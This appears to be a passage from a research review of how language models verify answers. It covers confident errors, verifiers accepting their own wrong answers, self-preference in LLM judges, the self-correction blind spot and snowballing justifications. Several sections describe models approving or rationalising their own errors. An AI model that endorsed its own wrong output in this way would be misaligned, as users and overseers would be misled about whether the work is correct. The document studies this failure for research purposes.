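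The errors were only slightly rarer with ten of the ordinary prompts than with the Alice and Bob introduction. With the ordinary prompts, three open-weight models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, and to 7% to 11% of the Natural Questions ones. With the Alice and Bob introduction, the ranges were 4% to 6% and 9% to 14%. Even an instruction to be truthful could trigger an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but it said the Arctic fox after a prompt that asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

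Between 9% and 43% of the errors under ordinary prompts were above the certainty cut-off, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, 40% of its errors were above the cut-off when certainty was measured by first-token probability, and 20% when it was measured by semantic entropy. Mistral got only about 9% of known Natural Questions items wrong under ordinary prompts, so confident errors were roughly 4% of known items by first-token probability. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives just under 1%.

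There is some evidence that the models do hold the right answer in these cases. Simhi and colleagues took the average difference between the model's activations for right and wrong answers, and added it to the activations while the model was answering. This supplies no new facts about the question, yet it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, compared with only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had failed all six times.

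Filters based on certainty miss confident errors almost by definition. *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, compared several ways of catching errors, including prompting the model to reflect on its answer. The prompt-based methods, which are more relevant to self-verification, did worst on confident errors, and methods that measure the model's certainty did next worst. Probes trained on the model's activations did best, and they performed only slightly worse on confident errors than on errors in general.

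This kind of error should still be easier to expose than a self-consistent one. By construction, the model answers correctly with the original prompt, so asking again without the misleading introduction would reveal a disagreement, though asking with another unhelpful introduction may not. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* compared the confident errors that the two introductions produced. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors therefore depend largely on the question and only partly on the wording around it.

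### Near-miss solutions

When the candidate is a worked solution, the verifier can inspect the steps as well as the final answer. This helps if a step is visibly wrong, but much less if every written step looks correct and the fault is something the solution left out.

Suppose the question is how many real numbers x satisfy x² = 2ˣ, and a model gives this solution:

1. Take logarithms of both sides, which gives 2 ln x = x ln 2.
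2. Divide by 2x, which gives (ln x)/x = (ln 2)/2.
3. The function (ln x)/x rises until x = e and falls after that, so it can take this value at most twice.
4. It takes the value at x = 2 and at x = 4, so there are two solutions.

The correct answer is three. Substitution confirms the two numbers the solution found, since 2² = 2² and 4² = 16 = 2⁴, but there is also a negative root. At x = −1, the left side of the equation is 1 and the right side is 0.5. At x = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. The two curves must therefore cross somewhere between, near x = −0.77, where both sides are about 0.59. The solution lost this root in step 1, because a negative number has no real logarithm. The algebra in step 2 and the claim about the shape of the function in step 3 are correct for positive x.

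To confirm the answer "two", the verifier has to check that 2 and 4 satisfy the equation and that no other number does. The first check is easy, because the solution supplies the numbers to substitute. The second is much closer to solving the problem again, because the solution supplies no other numbers to try and the verifier has to consider what it might have missed. A finished Sudoku grid doesn't have this difficulty, because the rules list everything that needs checking.

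Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, describe a real case of the same kind. They had 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and also check answers to them. When checking, the models had to explain their judgment before giving a verdict. In one problem, Paul and Jesse each choose a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even.

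There are 36 equally likely pairs. The sum is even if both numbers are odd, which happens in 25 pairs, or if both are 2, which happens in one. The probability is therefore 26/36, or 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed these cases correctly and stated that a 2 with an odd prime gives an odd sum. It then added all three probabilities, including the one for odd sums, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5 72B, the verifier, flagged that the solution had added a case it had just ruled out. It computed the correct answer, 13/18, and rejected the solution.

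GPT-4o made its mistake earlier. It wrote that both numbers must be odd for the sum to be even, since 2 is the only even prime, which overlooks the case in which both people choose 2. It then correctly counted the 25 remaining pairs and answered 25/36. The same verifier approved this solution and repeated the faulty step in its explanation, which covered the case of a 2 and an odd number but not the case of two 2s.

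Qwen2.5 72B solved this problem when it rejected the Llama solution, because a contradiction in that solution led it to calculate the probability itself. GPT-4o's solution contained no contradiction, and Qwen2.5 72B followed it step by step. So a verifier can miss a wrong solution even if it is able to solve the problem and writes out an explanation before its verdict.

Zhou and colleagues picked these two examples to illustrate their explanation, and in both the verifier was judging another model's work. They also looked for the pattern in a pool of 98,782 wrong responses, using another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check for surface faults (self-contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and the lack of a final answer). More capable generators produced fewer wrong solutions with such faults, and the verifiers rejected their wrong solutions less often. This fits the explanation, but it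 doesn't prove that the verifiers accepted these solutions because they lacked surface faults, since the solutions of stronger and weaker models differ in other ways too.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Crossing out both 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the correct value. The method is nonsense, and would wrongly reduce 16/63 to 1/3. A verifier that only compares the final answer with its own result will approve the first calculation, even though the argument for that answer is false.

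Most verification experiments can't detect this, because they score a candidate by its final answer alone. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, count a response as correct if its answer matches the reference. But they tell the verifier to "identify any mistakes or inaccurate information" in the response, so a verifier that rejects a right answer because its derivation is faulty is marked wrong for following its instructions.

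Suppose that 10 out of 100 right answers rest on faulty reasoning. A verifier that rejects those 10 and approves the rest has a true acceptance rate of 90%, while one that approves all 100 scores 100%. The false acceptance rate is the same for both, because it only covers wrong final answers. The usual two rates would therefore make the verifier that ignores the reasoning look better.

In one case that Zhou and colleagues print, a flawed argument survives a check even though the verdict is negative. The premises are that some mammals have teeth, platypuses have no teeth, platypuses are mammals and humans have teeth. The question is whether one can infer that platypuses are reptiles, and the options are yes, no and uncertain. The reference answer is "uncertain", because the premises don't rule out that a mammal is also a reptile.

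Llama 3.1 8B answered "uncertain", but its reasoning doesn't support that answer. It refers back to its own earlier statement that some mammals have no teeth, but it made no such statement. It also treats calling platypuses reptiles as contradicting the statement that they are mammals, but in that case the answer would have to be "no".

Qwen2.5 72B described this reasoning as mostly correct but rejected the response because its own answer was "no". Zhou and colleagues count this as the rejection of a right answer and use it to illustrate how a verifier's own wrong answer can lead it to reject a right one. But the verifier also missed the contradiction between the argument and its conclusion, and the table of four outcomes doesn't record this mistake. To count such failures, a grader has to read and mark the individual steps.

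## Does a model favour its own errors over those of others?

Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers to trivia questions, but this figure alone doesn't show that it favours its own mistakes. It might accept 68% of all wrong answers, whoever wrote them. At least four explanations can produce a high false acceptance rate:

- Leniency: the verifier accepts most answers, right or wrong, from any source.
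- Subtlety: the errors are hard to spot, so most verifiers would accept them.
- Ignorance: the verifier lacks the knowledge to see this particular error. This is likely when the same gap in knowledge caused the error in the first place.
- Authorship: the verifier accepts the answer because the text is its own, for instance because the style is familiar or because the prompt presents the answer as its own.

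Hiding who wrote an answer may be enough to solve the problem if a model accepts its errors because it wrote them, but it won't help if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

### Swapping wrong answers between models

Leniency and subtlety are the easiest to separate from the rest. Suppose models A and B each give 100 wrong answers, and each model then checks all 200 answers.

| | A's errors accepted | B's errors accepted |
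|---|---|---|
| **A as verifier** | 80 | 60 |
| **B as verifier** | 50 | 70 |

A is the more lenient verifier, accepting 140 errors to B's 120. Together, the models accept 130 errors from each set, so the two sets are equally subtle. If only leniency and subtlety mattered, A would accept 70 errors from each set and B would accept 60. Instead, each model accepts 10 more of its own errors than expected and 10 fewer of the other's.

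Jin and colleagues tested this with their six medical vision-language models. Each model checked every wrong answer the six had given on all five datasets, with the same prompt and in a new context. The prompt didn't reveal which model had written the answer. The models had given 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions, which led to 122,364 verdicts, one sixth of them on the verifier's own errors.

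They analysed the verdicts with a mixed-effects logistic model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows for groups of related observations. It treats the log-odds of acceptance as a sum:

log-odds of acceptance = leniency of the verifier + subtlety of the generator's errors + dataset + adjustments for the question + extra for own errors

The regression adjusts for the question, the individual input, and each pairing of a question with a verifier. It also estimates a separate term for each verifier that captures the effect of having produced the wrong answer itself. Exponentiating that term gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance are multiplied when the wrong answer is the verifier's own. A ratio of 1 would mean that acceptance does not depend on whether the verifier produced the error.

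All six ratios were well above 1. They ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu (95% confidence interval 2.06 to 2.62) to 8.53 for MedGemma (7.37 to 9.87).

MedGemma accepted 77% of its own errors, which is odds of about 3.4 to 1. Dividing by 8.53 gives odds of 0.4 to 1, so MedGemma would accept about 29% of comparable errors by other models. For Lingshu, the same calculation gives 46%, compared with 67% for its own errors.

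These conversions probably exaggerate the gap in overall rates, because the odds ratio applies to one question at a time. A ratio of 8.53 raises a 50% chance of acceptance to 90%, but a 98% chance only to 99.8%. The gap in overall rates is an average of large and small changes like these.

Jin and colleagues state that the result does not identify the mechanism. They list shared blind spots, answer style and other properties of the model as possible contributors. Hiding which model wrote an answer narrows the possibilities a little, because the verifier then receives identical prompts when two generators give the same wrong answer in the same words. Any preference for its own errors must therefore come from differences in the content or wording of the answers.

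A model could favour its own errors because of their content alone. Suppose a scan shows a spleen, but one model calls it a kidney and another calls it a liver. The first model may accept "kidney" and reject "liver" because it rates "kidney" as the more likely answer for this image. This would count as own-error dependence in the analysis, although the model hasn't recognised the answer as its own.

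Some of the effect of ignorance may also remain in the odds ratios. A model's own errors are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' errors include some on questions it got right, where it is better able to reject a false answer. The adjustment for each pairing of question and verifier should absorb some of this difference, but each pairing has at most six verdicts, and with so few the regression pulls the pairing's estimate towards the average.

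### Do verifiers also favour their own right answers?

If verifiers simply preferred their own text, they should also favour their own right answers. Jin and colleagues tested this on a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, split evenly between right and wrong for each combination of generator and dataset. All six verifiers judged every answer. The table shows how many percentage points more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment. The odds ratios come from the larger experiment.

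| Verifier | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. For MedGemma, the difference was 13 points, far less than the 48 points implied by converting its odds ratio. However, the smaller experiment is less precise because it had only about 100 wrong answers from each model.

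For right answers, the average preference was about 10 points. The two averages differ by 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for the verifier's own outputs can't fully explain the results for errors.

The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Gemma-4 accounts for a large part of the difference, while Phi-4 and MedGemma favoured their right answers slightly more than their wrong ones. No single verifier showed a significant difference in odds ratios after correction for multiple tests, and in four of the six the odds ratio went against the conclusion. The choice of scale also matters. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted about 97% of right answers, which left little room to favour its own, and its 10-point difference disappears when expressed as an odds ratio (0.99).

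A model may accept its own right answers more often than other models' right answers even if it doesn't favour its own text. The other models' right answers include some to questions it got wrong, and it may reject those because they conflict with the answer it would have given.

### Wrong answers the model did not write

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's errors with foils, which are wrong answers that Gemma did not produce. GPT-4o wrote three foils for each of 1,929 TriviaQA questions. The hard foil was a plausible alternative from the same category as the right answer. The easy foil was on the same topic but clearly wrong, and the unrelated foil came from a completely different domain. The prompt called each foil "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer".

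Gemma accepted 31% of the hard foils, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. On the same questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers.

The verifier and the questions were the same each time, so this roughly 15-fold range comes from the subtlety of the wrong answers.

The gap between 59% and 31% is much harder to interpret. Kumaran and colleagues used the same 1,929 questions in every condition, but Gemma's own errors exist only for the questions it got wrong, while the foils cover all the questions, including those Gemma could answer. When Gemma changed a foil to a different answer, the new answer was right 83% to 89% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly at the start.

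The knowledge gap could account for the whole difference. Suppose Gemma had answered 75% of the questions correctly, close to its accuracy in the main experiment. Suppose also that it accepted 59% of hard foils on the questions it got wrong, exactly the same as for its own errors, and 22% on the questions it got right. The overall rate for hard foils would then be

0.25 × 59% + 0.75 × 22% ≈ 31%

which is the observed figure, without any preference for its own answers. The published rates don't separate the two groups of questions, so they can't show whether this is what happened.

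Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tendency to answer yes could reflect the difficulty of the judgment, but also that it could be specific to answers Gemma generated itself. The experiment doesn't establish the second interpretation. Testing it properly would require comparing Gemma's own errors with foils that are about as tempting, using only the questions Gemma got wrong.

### When the preference is deserved

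Researchers have also studied models as judges of other models' work. Developers often show a judge model two responses to the same request and ask which is better. If the judge wrote one of them, it may favour that one.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as a model rating its own outputs higher than other texts that human annotators consider equally good. To test whether models prefer their own text because they can recognise it, they trained models to become better or worse at identifying their own news summaries. Self-preference rose linearly with the ability to recognise them. They also trained models on other properties of the text to check whether something besides recognition could explain the link.

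This is the most direct evidence for the authorship explanation, but it concerns summaries. The link between recognition and preference may be weaker for short answers, because an answer such as "left lung" has almost no room for a model's style to show, unlike a summary.

A judge that often chooses its own answer may also simply be right, because its answer is often the better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the deserved part of the preference from the undeserved part. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own response is better. Let L be the share of those in which it votes for itself, and let I be the share of the remaining comparisons in which it votes for itself even though the other response is better. Then

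votes for itself − a = (1 − a) × I − a × (1 − L)

The left side is how far the judge's votes for its own answers exceed the votes those answers deserve. The first term on the right is the votes it wrongly gives its own answers, and the second is the votes it wrongly withholds from them.

Suppose the judge's response is better in 70 of 100 comparisons, and the judge votes for itself in 63 of those and in 12 of the other 30. It votes for itself 75 times, only five more than it should, but 19 of its 100 votes are wrong. Twelve of these favour its own worse response, which resembles false acceptance, and in the other seven it fails to choose its own better response.

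Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured deserved and harmful self-preference on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Stronger models preferred their own responses more, but much of this preference was deserved because their responses were better. Models still showed a harmful preference for their own responses when those responses were wrong, particularly on questions they answered poorly.

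Much of a model's overall preference for its own answers is therefore deserved, but that can't explain why it votes for wrong ones. Ignorance can explain those votes, because a judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right.

### Comparing errors on the same question

Roytburg and colleagues test this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compares both with the same reference response, and the measure is

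extra preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for the other model's wrong answer)

If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 35% of the time and for the substitute 33% of the time, only 2 percentage points can come from the answer being its own, because the other 33 would arise for someone else's error too. Where several substitutes are available, the second rate is their average. Comparing against substitutes removes the main problem with the foil experiment, because both wrong answers belong to questions the judge got wrong.

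They applied the test to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery et al. and Chen et al., using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the measured preference for the judge's own wrong or inferior answers. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

The averages hide cases where the preference disappears and others where it remains large. On a reading comprehension test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers 30% of its votes, but it gave the substitutes about 6.5 points more. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35%, which was 6.5 points more than it gave the substitutes. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B kept 22.9 points of its original 43.5-point preference.

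The substitutes matched the judge's answers in outcome, but not necessarily in plausibility. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject the errors of stronger generators less often. A weak judge will often face substitutes from stronger models, whose more convincing errors could hide the judge's preference for its own. A strong judge may find the substitutes easier to reject, which would inflate the measured preference.

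The results for Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval fit this possibility. The extra preference was slightly negative for the three smallest models, which have up to 3 billion parameters. It rose to 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. The comparison doesn't show whether larger models really favour their own answers more or their substitutes are simply worse.

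Differences in format and controls may explain why these results don't match the large odds ratios for medical images. A judge choosing between two responses can see a better alternative, whereas a verifier with a single candidate can't. Jin and colleagues adjust for how subtle each generator's errors are but include errors on questions the verifier can answer. Roytburg and colleagues use only questions the judge got wrong but don't adjust for the subtlety of the substitutes. A study that combined these controls would give a better estimate of how much authorship adds. The evidence so far indicates that models tend to accept their own errors more often than those of others, but that authorship itself has only a modest and uneven effect.

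### The same error in two places

In the cross-generator experiment, the text was the model's own, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) instead gives models errors they didn't write and varies only where the errors appear. In one condition, Tsui places the error in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same words appear in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply.

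The simplest of the three datasets has 286 trivial tasks. In the printed example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either as the user's claim or as the start of the model's answer. The model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the error. The second dataset has 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error inserted by GPT-4.1. The third has 448 harder problems with errors that a language model actually made.

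Tsui measures how often the model reaches the right final answer in each condition and calculates

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that it makes no difference whether an error appears in the user's message or the model's own reply. A value of 1 means the model corrects some of the user's errors but never corrects the same errors in its own reply. If the model corrects none of the user's errors, Tsui sets the value to 0. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the errors in the school problems when they appeared in the user's message but only 1.9% when they appeared in its own reply, which gives a blind spot of 0.97.

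On average, 14 open-weight models without reasoning training were 64.5% less successful with errors in their own replies than with the same errors from a user. This figure is a relative reduction, not the share of their own errors that the models overlooked. The table shows the underlying averages.

| Dataset | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | 91% | 50% |
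| School mathematics problems | 88% | 18% |
| Harder mathematics problems | 62% | 20% |

Tsui also tested two Anthropic models and found average blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Models trained to reason at length had small or even negative blind spots, meaning that they sometimes corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors from others. Tsui attributes much of the difference to training data, because ordinary assistants' training examples rarely show a reply correcting itself. Adding the word "Wait" after the error made corrections much more common.

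The model corrects the same error in one of the two conditions, so ignorance can't explain the difference between them. A preference for its own writing can't explain it either, because the model didn't write the error. Moving the error changes both its apparent speaker and its position in the conversation, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role.

The experiment also differs from self-verification in that nobody asks the model to check anything, and when the error is in its own reply, it can simply stop. In the medical experiments, the user's message contained both the candidate answer and an explicit instruction to judge it, but the verifiers still accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Moving an error out of the model's reply may therefore encourage correction, but it doesn't prevent false acceptance.

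Tsui ran a separate test with real model errors. The blind-spot formula doesn't work for these, because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected in their own replies. The share corrected there is zero by definition, so the blind spot would be 100% if a model corrected any of its errors when they appeared in the user's message. The useful measure is the share of errors that the model corrects in the user's message.

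That share ranged from 4.3% to 10.8% for three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and factual questions. Tsui treats it as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The samples were small, with 76 to 274 errors each, and the lowest results are barely distinguishable from zero. The models might also have made some of the corrections if they had tried the same problem again without seeing the earlier answer.

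Llama 3.1 8B corrected 9.9% of its own errors on one mathematics collection, compared with 65.2% of the errors inserted into school problems. The collection is harder, but excluding its two sources of competition problems raises the correction rate only to 12.4%. The model left most of its own errors uncorrected even when they appeared to be someone else's.

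## Why do the errors of answering and checking go together?

If a model accepts false answers only modestly more often when it wrote them itself, most false acceptance must have another cause. The model's checks may tend to fail on the same questions as its answers. A short calculation shows how much this overlap matters.

For a question x, let w(x) be the chance that the model answers it wrongly, and let f(x) be the chance that it accepts a wrong answer to it. For a question picked at random, the chance of a wrong answer that the model then accepts is

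P(wrong and accepted) = E[w]E[f] + Cov(w, f)

E stands for the average over all questions. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when questions with a high w also tend to have a high f. Dividing by E[w] gives the false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate = E[f] + Cov(w, f) / E[w]

Suppose half of 1,000 questions are easy, with w = 0.1 and f = 0.2, and half are hard, with w = 0.7 and f = 0.8. The model gets 50 of the easy questions and 350 of the hard ones wrong. It accepts 10 of those 50 wrong answers and 280 of those 350, or 72.5% of all 400, although f averages only 50%. In the formula, E[w]E[f] is 0.2 and the covariance adds 0.09.

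An experimenter who showed this verifier one wrong answer to each question would measure 50%, because easy and hard questions would count equally. But the model's own errors come mostly from the questions it is worst at checking.

The same thing can happen within a single question. Suppose a model looking at a scan answers "kidney" 30% of the time and "liver" 10% of the time, both wrongly. When asked to check these answers, it accepts "kidney" 90% of the time and "liver" 10%. If it checked each answer equally often, its false acceptance rate would be 50%. Among the errors it makes, the rate is (0.27 + 0.01) / 0.40, or 70%.

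The formula describes the overlap without explaining it. Anything that makes both answering and checking harder will produce a positive covariance.

Some statistics appear to measure the overlap but can be high just because the verifier is lenient. Jin and colleagues report that the odds of a mistaken verdict are 56 times higher when the candidate answer is wrong than when it is right. But a verifier that approved nine out of ten answers at random would have a ratio of 81, since it would misjudge about 90% of wrong answers (odds of 9) and 10% of right ones (odds of 1/9).

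A better measure comes from checking each wrong answer twice. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, treats the chance of acceptance as a number that varies from one wrong answer to the next. If the two verdicts on an answer are independent apart from that number, then

share accepted twice = (mean chance of acceptance)² + variance

In the example, the mean is 0.725 and its square is about 0.53, but the verifier would accept 56.5% of its errors twice, because nearly all the errors that pass the first check come from the hard half. Two verdicts per error are therefore enough to estimate how unevenly the risk is spread. Han tested the method only on synthetic data.

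### Solving the problem again

A verifier can check an answer by answering the question again and comparing the two answers. The errors of answering and checking then overlap automatically, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer whenever it repeats it. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, and otherwise answers correctly. A second attempt gives the wrong answer on 50% of all questions on average. But most of the model's errors are on the first half, so a second attempt repeats (0.81 + 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 82%, of them.

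Jin and colleagues tested this directly with their six medical models. They had each model answer a sample of the questions it had got wrong again, with the same image but in a new context that hid its original answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. Their more detailed breakdown of 1,503 wrong answers gives a slightly lower figure, with 1,138 repeated or compatible errors (75.7%), 240 different or unresolved ones (16.0%), and 125 right answers (8.3%). On questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would correct half the errors, the models corrected 13.9%.

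Part of this result is expected, because a model that always picks its most probable token will repeat its answer if the prompt is the same, whatever caused the error. The experiment shows that the errors are stable, so a verifier that solves the problem again will usually approve them. It doesn't show that a verifier will approve them when asked only whether an answer is correct.

A comparison of the two kinds of check helps with that question. When Jin and colleagues used re-solving as the check and accepted a candidate if the new answer matched it, the models accepted about 90% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, averaged over the five datasets. With the ordinary check, they accepted about 73% and 84%. (The rates for right answers follow from the published balanced accuracy.)

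These averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.36 for re-solving and 0.38 for the ordinary check. The ordinary check therefore separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as a second attempt did, as one would expect if both draw on the same knowledge. But it rejected more candidates, both right and wrong, so it isn't simply a hidden second attempt.

### When there is no shortcut

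Re-solving should matter less for problems with an easier way to check an answer. Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks to see where verification helps most. Their full study covers 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The benchmark comparison uses the 21 that received further training after pretraining. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

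Two benchmarks test mathematics. GSM8K has school word problems, and AIME is a competition for high-school students. Two more, Sudoku and 3SAT, are puzzles. In 3SAT, the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is true. The verifier can check an assignment by going through the clauses one at a time. The other five are matrix multiplication, common-sense questions (CSQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

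Checking raised accuracy more on the mathematics and puzzle benchmarks than on the other five. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to there being no shortcut for checking factual answers. If so, the same gap in knowledge could lead a model both to give a wrong answer and to accept it.

They also group matrix multiplication with the tasks that have no shortcut, although it has one. To test whether C is the product of A and B, one can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This avoids multiplying two full matrices, and if C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The low gains suggest that the models didn't use this method, though it saves little work when the matrices are small.

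The comparison between tasks is a correlation, and the benchmarks differ in more than how easy their answers are to check. Verifier gain also depends on how often the generator is right. The verifier in the first worked example added 8 points at an accuracy of 60%, but it would add only about 3 at 90%. Lu and colleagues also found that self-verification produced little gain on any task, including the puzzles. Sudoku has a shortcut for checking, so the lack of one can't explain the small gain there. However, some of the models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

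Controlled experiments can test more directly whether a missing fact causes the failure. Jin and colleagues used 40 medical images, each with one region in a known position. They asked whether the region's centre was left or right of the middle of the image, or above or below it, and had five models check both possible answers. One version of the prompt had no extra fact, another included the coordinate that settles the question, and a third included the coordinate on the other axis, which is true but irrelevant.

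The share of attempts that ended in a correct verdict was 48% with no extra fact, 44% with the irrelevant coordinate and 57% with the deciding one. The 13-point difference between the two coordinates (95% confidence interval 9 to 17) is good evidence that lacking the relevant fact causes some of the failures, since everything else was the same. Jin and colleagues describe this outcome measure as exploratory because they chose it after seeing that some outputs contained no usable verdict. The deciding coordinate's advantage remained when they counted those outputs in the way least favourable to it.

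The models also often failed to apply a fact they had been given. Even when the prompt included the deciding coordinate, only about 60% of the usable verdicts were right. Someone told that a point is 30% of the way across an image could place it on the left without seeing the image, so this failure isn't a gap in knowledge.

Showing the models where to look didn't reliably help either. Marking the relevant region on the image lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points, but it also lowered the acceptance of right ones by 6.4. Cropping the image to that region lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right ones by 23.8. In another test, Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one from the same dataset. The models still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 79.6% of the right ones. This suggests that many approvals depended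 on what was plausible for that kind of image and question, not on details specific to the image. It doesn't show that the models ignored the image, because the replacement may have shown the same finding.

### Similar solutions

If shared knowledge and habits cause the overlap, a verifier should also accept more wrong answers from other models that resemble it. Lu and colleagues tested this with 12 of their models, the three smallest from each of four families. They converted every solution into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. For each pair of models, they computed the cosine between the two models' solution vectors for each problem and averaged it over all problems. A higher average means more similar solutions.

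Counting each model separately as solver and verifier, Lu and colleagues compared 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own. Across families, verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a strong correlation. The correlations had the same direction when similarity was measured by the probability the verifier assigned to the solver's text. Lu and colleagues prefer the cosine measure because almost any model assigns a high probability to plain, predictable text.

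They interpret this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own, but other explanations also fit the data. Two models that solve most problems correctly tend to write similar solutions, so similarity partly reflects accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make errors that are harder to reject. Two strong models could therefore have similar solutions and a high rate of false acceptance without the similarity causing the false acceptance.

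The measure is also an average over right and wrong solutions for each pair of models, so it doesn't show whether a verifier accepted a particular wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Testing this would require comparing wrong answers that match the verifier's own answer with equally plausible wrong answers to the same question that don't. The similarity analysis leaves out self-verification because each model would contribute only one point, so applying its result to a model's own errors extends the trend beyond the pairs that Lu and colleagues measured.

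### Anchoring and commitment to earlier text

A proposed answer may influence the verdict simply by being in the prompt, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A verifier might reject an error if it worked out its own answer first, but accept the same error if it sees the proposed answer from the start.

Hiding the candidate answer removes this influence, and the medical models still corrected only about 8% of their errors, so anchoring can't be the main reason for most of them. It may still matter when a fresh attempt would give a different answer. In the 255 Phi-4 cases described earlier, for example, the model accepted one answer but gave another when asked afresh, so solving the problem again can't explain those approvals. But Phi-4 usually accepted the other answer too, which is consistent with either general leniency or anchoring.

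Jin and colleagues also tested a method in which the model describes the image before seeing the candidate answer. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 73% to 59%, and acceptance of right answers fell from about 84% to 74%. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.38 to 0.43, so the method mainly made the models less willing to accept any answer. Because the candidates were the same under both procedures, the experiment shows that the procedure had an effect. It doesn't show that anchoring was responsible, since describing the image might help even if the candidate were visible throughout.

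*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang et al., 2023) describes a related effect called snowballing. A model that begins its reply with a wrong answer may go on to justify it with further false claims, including some that it can identify as false when asked about them separately. The model predicts every later token from text that includes the wrong answer, so a justification is a more probable continuation than a reversal. Tsui's later experiments fit this account. Models corrected an error much more often when it was in the user's message than when it was in their own reply.

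Snowballing probably contributed to the Avianca exchange, but it can't explain false acceptance in the standard tests, where the verifier has no earlier reply to stay consistent with.

### Recognising an answer the model cannot recall

If a model answers a factual question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge, it should also fail to check the answer correctly. But a model may be able to recognise an answer that it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this in *The Future of Facts* by teaching models invented facts, so that they could control the amount of training.

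The researchers wrote 150 facts on subjects such as medicine, politics and science, with ten training sentences for each. One invented fact was that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open-weight models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. At each stage, they asked each model what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali does, and whether a wrong alternative does.

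Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on invented facts, and all eight learned to check the facts before they could produce them. At some stages, a model could tell right answers from wrong ones at well above chance but almost never gave the right answer itself. With more training, both abilities usually reached a high level and the gap between them closed, though it never closed for the smallest Phi model. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more gradually and settled at a higher level.

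This may explain both the overlap and its limits. A model with too little exposure to a fact can neither give the answer nor check it, so w and f are both high. With plenty of exposure, both are low. In between, the model may fail to give the answer but still reject a wrong one. Because Davidson and colleagues controlled the training, they could show that exposure affects both abilities, which they couldn't have shown by comparing existing benchmarks.

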